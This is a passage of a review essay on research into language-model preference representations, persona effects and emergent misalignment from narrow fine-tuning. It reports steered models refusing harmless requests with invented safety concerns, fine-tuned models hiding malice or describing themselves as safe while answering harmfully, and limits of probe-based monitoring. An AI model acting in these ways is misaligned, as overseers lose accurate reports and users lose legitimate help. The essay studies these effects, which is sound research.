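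The steering worked only in layers 17 to 26. In a second experiment, the team replaced the activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This flipped Gemma's choice in about 84 per cent of 200 sampled cases. The rate was still about 75 per cent when the tasks had numbers instead of letters as labels, but only 31 per cent when the team swapped both tasks for unrelated ones. Replacing the activations in a single layer worked mainly in layers 28 to 34. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate each task as it processes the task's words, and then, at the end of the message, to store both the preferred task and that task's position.

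Steering with no second task present gives evidence that the vector makes a task more attractive and not just more prominent, since prominence doesn't obviously explain the results. When the team pushed Gemma along the vector during open-ended conversation, its stated willingness to do a task moved from 0 to 12 on a scale meant to run from 1 to 10. With a strong negative push, Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. With a strong positive push, it complied with 65 per cent of a set of harmful requests it normally refused every time, and it sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it.

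But when the team removed the vector from Gemma's activations, Gemma still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Oddly, removing a random direction had more effect, with agreement between about 75 and 96 per cent. This may be because a few of a language model's activations are often far larger than the rest, and a random direction overlaps with them slightly, while the preference vector may mostly avoid them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so the others can make up for the loss of one.

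Steering hardly worked in Qwen. The probe was slightly more accurate than in Gemma, but a push of the same size moved choices by only about 6 points, and pushing up to 40 times harder made little difference. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen processes each word with a small selection of its components, which can weaken this kind of steering. Still, the result shows that a probe can predict preferences very accurately from a direction that has little detectable effect on them.

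Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes a scale that only summarises choices from one that helps to produce them. A utility model is the first kind. Williams seems right to call the Gemma result the strongest evidence so far for something close to the second kind, but also to conclude from the removal experiment that the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

### The assistant's probe and the villain's preferences

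To test whether personas share the vector, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six characters with different tastes. Besides Damien Kross, the characters were a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers fitted a separate utility model to each character's choices. They then applied the probe trained on the default assistant, unchanged, to Gemma's activations under each persona prompt.

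The evil persona slightly tended to dislike what the assistant liked (their utilities correlated at −0.146). The assistant's probe still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243.

The negative figure lets us estimate the result if nothing is shared. Suppose the probe had learned only to recognise lesson plans and other things the assistant likes. It would still score them highly under the evil prompt, so it would be wrong about the villain more often than right. If it tracked the assistant's tastes with its usual accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to the villain's tastes, its scores should correlate with the villain's utilities at about 0.87 × −0.146, or −0.13. The actual correlation is positive, so some of what the probe detects must have changed to match the new character.

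But the assistant and the villain only partly share an evaluator. The probe's predictions account for about 76 per cent of the variation in the assistant's own utilities and 6 per cent in the villain's (these figures are the squared correlations). If both characters used exactly the same representation, the probe should predict both about equally well, apart from differences in how accurately the team could measure their preferences.

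The results were similar for the other characters. The team trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the default, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions correlated with the tested persona's utilities (about 0.44 on average) more strongly than the two personas' utilities correlated with each other. But among the non-default characters, a probe's predictions correlated more with the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67) than with those of the one it was tested on (0.43), so much of what such a probe detects is specific to one character.

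The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the worst at predicting the others. The slacker wants whatever takes the least effort, so its probe could probably succeed by detecting short, easy tasks, which would help little in predicting what a villain wants. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona and the best at predicting the others.

With the total number of tasks fixed at 2,000, a probe's average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 when it was trained on one persona to 0.71 when it was trained on four. A probe that has to fit several personas can't rely on features that matter to only one of them, so it may have picked up a component they share. The improvement may also have come simply from a larger training set being more likely to include a persona that resembles the new one.

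Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to every persona and found none. They tested whether all the personas had underlying assistant-like preferences that biased the predictions towards them. After they accounted for the two personas involved in each test, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's, and tended away from the evil persona's. The personas therefore share part of the way Gemma represents preferences, whatever those preferences are.

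The steering results suggest more sharing than the prediction results do. Steering with the assistant's vector could shift every prompted persona's choices almost all the way in either direction, and could make the evil persona pick helpful tasks. This shows that the vector doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona prompt, since the evil persona would then have picked the harmful task whichever one the team steered towards. In open conversation, positive steering raised the evil persona's score for evil from 3.1 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1, but left the ordinary assistant's score at the bottom.

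The steering and prediction results are compatible. Steering can succeed even if a persona's choices depend only slightly on the vector, because the experimenter can shift the activations along it by much more than they normally vary. Prediction depends on how much of the natural variation in a persona's preferences lies along the vector. Together, the results suggest that every prompted persona in Gemma is sensitive to this direction but also relies on others. The team found a second direction that tracked persona preferences almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first.

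In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they write that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas they tested. The newer wording fits the numbers much better.

### Traits that change with the character

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, emphasises the differences between personas. Researchers usually extract a trait vector, such as one for assertiveness, while the model is in its default persona. This study extracted the vectors again under prompted personas and found that the representation of the same trait differed materially from one persona to another. The differences were consistent across traits and personas. Vectors that differed more in direction also differed in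 how they steered behaviour and how well they worked as probes.

Some of this could come from how researchers make such vectors. An assertive mathematician and an assertive villain say different things, so vectors made by subtracting average activations may partly reflect the subject matter. But the vectors also change behaviour differently when used for steering, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as an artefact.

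*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about refusal. Late layers control whether a refusal the model has already computed reaches the output, and treating refusal as one isolated direction misses its dependence on the persona. A probe fitted to the polite default persona may therefore fail when the model adopts a different one, which is a problem for developers who want to monitor models with probes.

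The findings conflict less with those of Gilg and colleagues than the titles suggest. The average cosine between the directions of Gilg and colleagues' seven probes was only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31, so by that measure the personas' preference vectors also look quite different. But a low cosine is ambiguous, because two probes can point in different directions and still make the same predictions. This can happen when two properties of the activations always rise and fall together and each probe uses a different one. Testing a probe on another persona avoids this ambiguity, and that test showed moderate sharing.

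Traits and preferences may also work differently from each other. A trait such as assertiveness is a way of behaving, and each character may be assertive in its own way. A scale of preference could be more abstract, with each character placing its own likes and dislikes on it.

Williams discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of emotion representations for whoever is currently speaking and another for the other party. The model uses the same two sets for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and the researchers found no significant representations reserved for the assistant. The preference vector could work the same way, representing what the current speaker wants, whoever that is. Such a shared representation wouldn't show that the model has desires of its own apart from those of its personas, since an actor also has to keep track of what a character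 wants without wanting it.

### A network built to evaluate

A reward model is a useful comparison because it has a single evaluator by design. Developers make one by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, the reward. They use the reward to train other models. If h is the activation at the last word of an answer, the reward is

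r = w · h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α,

where w is a fixed readout direction and α is the angle between it and the activation. Rewards are positive when the angle is below 90 degrees.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. They matched the harmful and sound answers for length and hedging, and tested the models on pairs that a different language model had written. Before fine-tuning, the reward model built from Llama never gave the harmful answer the higher score. On the seven subjects it hadn't been trained on, it did so in 86 per cent of pairs after medical training and 97 per cent after financial training.

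The control was the same model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The table shows, for some of the tests, how often each version gave the harmful answer a higher reward.

| Test question | Before training | After politeness training | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home safety advice | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
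| Relationship advice | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 0% | 0% | 69% | 90% |
| Having one wish granted | 4% | 1% | 34% | 55% |
| Being ruler of the world | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The preference for harm spread to all seven other advice topics. It was much weaker on questions that don't ask for advice, although the question about a wish was a partial exception. The model lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models and 7 to 11 points on the test's safety section, where its preferences did not invert. So even a network with exactly one evaluator didn't start to treat bad as good in general. Finding that a language model's misalignment is mostly confined to one kind of task is therefore not evidence against a shared evaluator.

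Before training, the activations for sound answers were on average 77.9 degrees from the readout direction and those for harmful answers 92.8 degrees, a gap of 14.9 degrees. Training for politeness narrowed the gap to 1.2 degrees, with sound answers still closer. Harmful training turned the activations slightly further, so that harmful answers were closer by 1.0 to 1.4 degrees. The readout direction itself hardly moved.

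The reversal therefore occurs in nearly every pair, but it is small. Before training, sound answers scored an average of 37 reward points higher than harmful ones, and afterwards harmful answers scored about 3 points higher. After ten of the 63 training steps, squeezing had removed 70 per cent of the original gap, but the sound answer still scored higher in more than 90 per cent of pairs. Squeezing probably makes a reversal easier, though Puri and Prakash haven't shown that it is necessary.

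This complicates the prediction that the effects of training spread widely only when it alters the evaluator. Here the readout stayed fixed, but the effects of changing its inputs spread to seven new subjects. The inputs must overlap a great deal across subjects, perhaps because the underlying language model already represented what harmful advice has in common.

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models that the reward models were built from, using the same pairs. In the Llama version, the harmful answer was the more probable one in 25 per cent of pairs before training, 54 to 56 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 to 71 per cent after direct preference optimisation. These results don't establish that language models resist inversion because they have no single evaluator. The probability of an answer depends on its wording and style as well as on anything like approval, so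 it is too different from a reward model's score to support that conclusion.

Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues that gives better evidence of a general evaluative direction in a language model. They used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to find one emoji in a text-based maze and avoid another. The activations for success and failure pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the failure direction to the model's activations during unrelated tasks made it doubt its answers, repeatedly abandon its reasoning and refuse more requests. This had the same effects in a copy of the model that had never been trained on the maze, so the narrow training seems to have connected the emojis to a very general direction that already existed. Williams doubts that this direction compares options, because it appears to track how well a task is going.

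### Does the vector survive emergent misalignment?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the preference vector still governs choices in an emergently misaligned model. A simple test would be to find the vector in ordinary Gemma, fine-tune the model on bad medical advice, and steer the fine-tuned model with the original vector. If steering still worked and harmful tasks now scored higher on the vector, the training would have changed which tasks the model favours but not the vector it uses to score them. If steering failed, the fine-tuned model would be choosing in some other way.

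Two experiments by Gilg and colleagues come close to testing this, and their results suggest opposite answers. One used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities correlated with the ordinary model's at −0.14, and the ordinary model's probe predicted them at 0.25. Both figures are nearly the same as those for Gemma when prompted to act as a villain. But the team chose the best of five layers for each character, which inflates the probe's result, and the training was meant to produce a malicious character.

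In the other experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. Half of the training examples were sadistic answers, and the other half were bad medical and financial advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. The resulting model picked the harmful task in 78 per cent of pairs. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's at 0.05, so the probes barely transferred between the personas. This could mean that training a persona into the weights gives it a separate set of preference representations. However, steering also failed in Qwen, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their personas more separate in any case.

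Research on truth gives another reason not to assume that results from prompted personas apply to misaligned models. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and compared them with an emergently misaligned version. Probes for truth pointed in nearly the same direction before and after the role-play training, with a cosine of about 0.97. In the misaligned model the cosine was about 0.58, although only 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The misaligned model also stood by false claims 56 per cent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 per cent for the role-play models.

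This kind of shift isn't specific to misalignment, since a more intensive form of character training lowered the cosine further, to 0.40. The old direction also remained useful, because probes from the original model still detected the misaligned model's greater acceptance of falsehoods at least as strongly as new probes did. A preference vector might likewise change direction during harmful training and still be good enough to predict, or even steer, what the model chooses.

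## Does narrow fine-tuning produce one consistent character?

If harmful fine-tuning gives a model a new character, everything the model does should fit that character. A malicious assistant would give harmful advice, describe itself in a way that suits its aims, and express the same view when asked a question again. Fine-tuning should have similar effects if it instead changes a shared evaluator, meaning a single standard of good and bad that the model uses both to make choices and to describe itself. If the model's choices and self-descriptions stop matching, either they were always separable or the training has damaged the model.

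### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for such mismatches. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on six harmful datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous activities and sensitive social topics, repeating each question ten times, and another model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one cautious and fair and the other harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

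The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice picked the harmful description in 96 to 100 per cent of 150 trials. Within ten tries, they gave a harmful answer to between 87 and 93 per cent of the questions. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas, because what the models say about themselves matches what they do. The other three models, the inverted personas, picked the safe description every time, but within ten tries they gave a harmful answer to 65 per cent of the questions after training on code, 92 per cent after legal advice and 97 per cent after security advice.

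Scoring each question by the worst of ten answers may exaggerate the mismatch. A model with a one-in-ten chance of giving a harmful answer each time would also reach 65 per cent, and its description of itself as similar to the safe system would be partly justified. But this doesn't explain the split, because the security model gave harmful answers to more questions than any of the coherent models did.

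In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and had to say which it was more likely to write. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked their own harmful answers 99, 93 and 88 per cent of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time and its harmful ones only 14 per cent. These results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer. A model could get results like these just by always picking the harmful answer, or always the harmless one. The test therefore mostly repeats the question about the two AI systems.

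The same datasets divided Llama-3.1-70B in the same way, though less sharply:

| Training data | Picked the harmful description | Picked its own answer when that was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

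The inverted models would fit the persona hypothesis if they were playing liars, since someone who slips security holes into a program would hardly admit it. But a liar trying to pass as safe should also avoid openly harmful answers to questions about stereotypes, and these models gave them. If a malicious character might describe itself as either safe or harmful, self-descriptions can't test the persona hypothesis.

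How the datasets were written may matter more than their subjects. The three that produced coherent personas all come from Turner, Soligo and colleagues. The legal and security advice comes from Chua, Betley and colleagues, and the code from Betley and colleagues. Chua and colleagues have also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. If a model trained on their medical data picked the safe description, the split would have more to do with how each team wrote its examples than with the subject.

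A model's description of itself can also change while its behaviour stays the same. When Weckauff and colleagues trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice, the models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but gave harmful answers about as often. Training models to claim consciousness after the bad advice reduced both their self-rated misalignment and their harmful answers. Text denying consciousness reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the reduction may not depend on the claim itself.

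The team then looked for the two dispositions in the model's activations. They computed one direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and another by comparing answers in which the model rated itself misaligned with those in which it rated itself aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and probes trained on one task did not reliably work on the other. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, though they call the analysis preliminary.

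The directions were just as close to right angles in the coherent models as in the inverted ones, so the angle between them can't explain why some models are inverted. The self-assessment direction was computed by averaging activations over the words of the model's answer, so it may partly represent the words or numbers the model had just written, such as a low score. Activations from before the answer would give a better test.

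### Contradictions between one answer and the next

A model could also fail to have one character by changing its position each time someone asks the same question. Graham and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned in several ways, using the same 175 clear questions on which commercial models were so consistent. They measured how widely the 20 answers to each question spread over incompatible positions as the entropy

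H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. Raising e to the power H converts this into the number of equally common positions that would give the same spread.

| How 20 answers divide | Entropy H | Equivalent number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 0 | 1 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 13, 4 and 3 | 0.89 | 2.4 |

The commercial models averaged 0.06, while GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged 0.89. Other training sets rewarded exploiting a stated measure of success, mentioned excrement, or contained economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. All of them made GPT-4.1 contradict itself more, though some only slightly.

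A partly misaligned model will contradict itself to some extent. If half its answers are malicious and half are ordinary, the answers take two positions and the model scores 0.69. The insecure-code model's average is higher than two positions can produce, so it can't simply be alternating between a good character and a bad one. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. When it was asked how it differed from a standard assistant, one answer was that it could generate malware, and another was that it was specially designed to write love letters.

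The contradictions extend to matters of fact. Graham and colleagues asked 20 short questions, nearly all factual, such as whether goldfish have a three-second memory. They worded each question in three ways, for example by offering a tip or making a threat. The insecure-code model didn't give a consistent set of answers to any of the 20, and most of the variation appeared even when the wording stayed the same. It is hard to see why a change of values or a malicious character would make a model answer factual questions inconsistently.

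Lost ability explains part of the inconsistency. The insecure-code model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 94 to 78 per cent. When the team added written reasoning to the training examples, the score recovered to 93 per cent, but the entropy fell only from 0.89 to about 0.62. Several other models gave contradictory answers with no measurable loss of mathematical ability.

The test can't distinguish an incoherent model from one that picks a character at random at the start of each conversation and keeps to it. The second kind would contradict itself across 20 separate conversations but be consistent within each one. The persona selection model allows for this, because in it post-training leaves a distribution over characters. An experimenter could separate the two cases by asking several questions in each conversation and checking whether, for example, the conversations in which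 the model claims to want power also contain worse medical advice.

One of the models gives more direct evidence against a well-formed character. Its training data consist of harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier work reported that the model adopts Hitler's persona. It often answers as Hitler when a user asks "Who are you?" But Graham and colleagues found that it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" A model playing Hitler should not usually say that the user is Hitler too. This model seems instead to have learned to mention Hitler whenever identity comes up.

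Adding one ordinary example to the training data for every slanted one restored normal consistency in the economics models. These had been among the milder cases, and the team didn't try adding ordinary data with insecure code. They also trained a model on a version of the Hitler data in which most examples were ordinary and only prompts with a trigger got Hitler's answers. When the trigger was present, this model still confused the user's identity with its own. Ordinary data may therefore limit the confusion to certain prompts without giving the model a consistent character.

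### How much of this comes from any fine-tuning?

Graham and colleagues did not include a model trained on secure code, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the harmful data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* makes this comparison in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. Each model played 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item moral questionnaire as each one, rating every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

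The study measured repeatability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Repeatability fell by 75 per cent after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code. The average standard deviation rose to roughly 4 times and 2.5 times its original value, respectively. The harmless secure-code training therefore appears to account for most of the damage when measured by repeatability, but about half when measured by standard deviation.

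Unstable ratings usually moved by only one point after training on secure code, but often by two or more after training on insecure code. The models also gave more extreme ratings. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of answers before training, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code. No model did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without mistakes. The damage therefore seems to affect how the models play characters more than their general ability.

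In one of the Qwen models, activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. The difference was small in most layers and clearest in the last few. This drop supports the idea that the model distinguishes characters less well, because moving every character the same distance towards malice would not have reduced the number of directions.

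Most of the insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly when they answered as themselves, whereas the original models rated both low when told to play a toxic character. This fits the inverted persona that Weckauff and colleagues found after training on insecure code, and it is some evidence against the view that the training simply selects a villainous character.

### Preferences after fine-tuning, and a dispute about damage

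Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) argues that many model organisms are too damaged to stand in for realistic AI systems. The team tested emergently misaligned models, models trained to have characters such as a poet or a mathematician, and models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden flaws such as secret loyalties. They fitted a utility model to each model's choices and used it to calculate how decisive the model was, meaning how far its choices were from coin flips. Almost every model organism was much less decisive than the model it came from.

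The loss appeared in models with harmless quirks as well as harmful ones, so a change towards bad values can't be the general cause. A model may also become less decisive by this measure and still care about outcomes. Suppose one character always prefers A to B and another always prefers B to A. A model that plays the first in 70 per cent of samples and the second in the rest will score |2 × 0.7 − 1|, or 0.4, on that pair, although each character is completely decisive. Like resampling, the measure pools answers from separate conversations, so it can't distinguish a mix of decisive characters from one indecisive character.

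The post also describes more obvious faults. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used its thinking section properly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent before training. Some models repeated their training data without being asked about it. The training documents described a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2 per cent of 18,584 outputs mentioned it or the fictional laboratory that made it. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41 per cent had nothing to do with the prompt. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model answered PRISM-4's style of communication.

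Commenters on the post disputed much of this. One of AuditBench's creators said they had trained the Qwen models in a format without thinking sections, which probably caused the broken thinking, and that their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter accepted that the loss of decisiveness might be real but found the rest of the evidence weak. The drop in general knowledge was tiny except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, and a model trained to be poetic shouldn't be expected to follow precise formatting instructions. Predicting ordinary web text less well is also not clearly a fault in a chatbot. On this view, the models are worse assistants because they were trained to behave in ways that conflict with being a good assistant.

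That is a good defence of the character-trained models, since they are meant to follow instructions differently. It works less well for the loss of decisiveness, because a poet can still have firm preferences between outcomes. The commenter also thought such side effects don't matter for research on emergent misalignment. They may not matter if the aim is only to show that harmful behaviour spreads, but they do if researchers want to infer from the spread how the original model's values were connected.

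### Traces of the training data

Narrow training also leaves traces in a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 random web texts to a fine-tuned model and to the model it came from. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five word positions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the resulting direction translated into words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering the model with this direction made it bring up investment returns when asked for a joke about a barista.

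Across 33 model organisms, an AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many messages. The ordinary post-training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no such trace.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can reduce its error by representing finance all the time. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, predictions of the training data got worse, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two of the three models tested. So when researchers look for a direction behind misalignment by subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one, the direction they find may contain the subject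 of the training as well as the change in behaviour.

The earlier study found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace that fine-tuning left in a model's activations, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, could not reproduce this reliably. Szablewski's team trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training recipes and adjusted the recipes so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to detect from the activations in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

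The training recipe strongly affected how easily the quirk could be detected, and the best recipe for one quirk was often not the best for another. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when they were added to an existing stage of post-training or when one model learned them from another model's answers. For models that learned from another model's answers, an investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for directly trained models. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so most of the difference between recipes is not random variation between runs.

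These models have only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for submarines may not behave like a value. Still, training can make two models that behave alike differ greatly inside. A direction found in one emergently misaligned model may therefore partly reflect the training method, and finding it in other models trained the same way doesn't rule this out.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found similar differences in the damage that training does. They took 80 small models that supervised fine-tuning had taught a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained the original model on the same rules with direct preference optimisation. The retrained models conversed better, and their written reasoning looked much more like the original model's. Adding chat data was less dependable, and in some of the other models they examined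 it came with worse conversation. They recommend moving a finished model part of the way back to the original:

W = W₀ + q (W₁ − W₀),

where W₀ and W₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q undoes more of the damage but also weakens the intended behaviour.

### Separate values or a blurred map?

*on model organisms 1* distinguishes studying what an intervention does from studying a model because it has a certain property. If fine-tuning breaks the model, the breakage is a valid result in the first kind of study, but in the second it makes the model a poor substitute for, for example, a future AI that is malicious and competent. Mapping values is more demanding than either, because it uses the result of an intervention to infer how the model was organised beforehand.

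Damage could distort that inference in both directions. A model that becomes erratic may score worse on honesty, care and fairness all at once, which could make them look linked when they are not. Damage could also hide a real link. If a model's self-description and conduct originally depended on the same representation, crude training might break that connection and make the two look as though they had always been separable.

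The contradictions under resampling look more like general damage to the model than a breakdown specific to its values, because they affect facts as well as values, and fine-tuning on secure code causes some of the same instability. The inverted personas are harder to explain as damage. A model that picks the safe description in all 150 trials is behaving consistently, and random damage would not divide the same six datasets into the same two groups in both Qwen and Llama. At least in these fine-tuned models, harmful behaviour and self-description are partly separable.

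Broad misalignment also seems to be more than damage. Minder and colleagues retrained models on bad financial, medical and sports advice with ordinary chat mixed in. The added chat weakened traces of the training data, but the misalignment persisted. The subject of the advice affected the rate of misalignment much more than the mixing did. Models trained with and without the chat data gave similarly coherent answers, so a general loss of coherence doesn't explain the difference in alignment between subjects.

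Researchers could combine the two lines of work by running Weckauff and colleagues' tests on models trained more gently, using direct preference optimisation, mixed data or weights moved part of the way back towards the original model's. They would have to keep the rate of harmful answers the same across methods, as Szablewski and colleagues did for their quirks. If the security-trained model still described itself as safe once its answers were as stable as the original model's, damage would no longer plausibly explain the mismatch between its self-description and its conduct. If the two came to match, the inverted persona would probably be a result of crude training.
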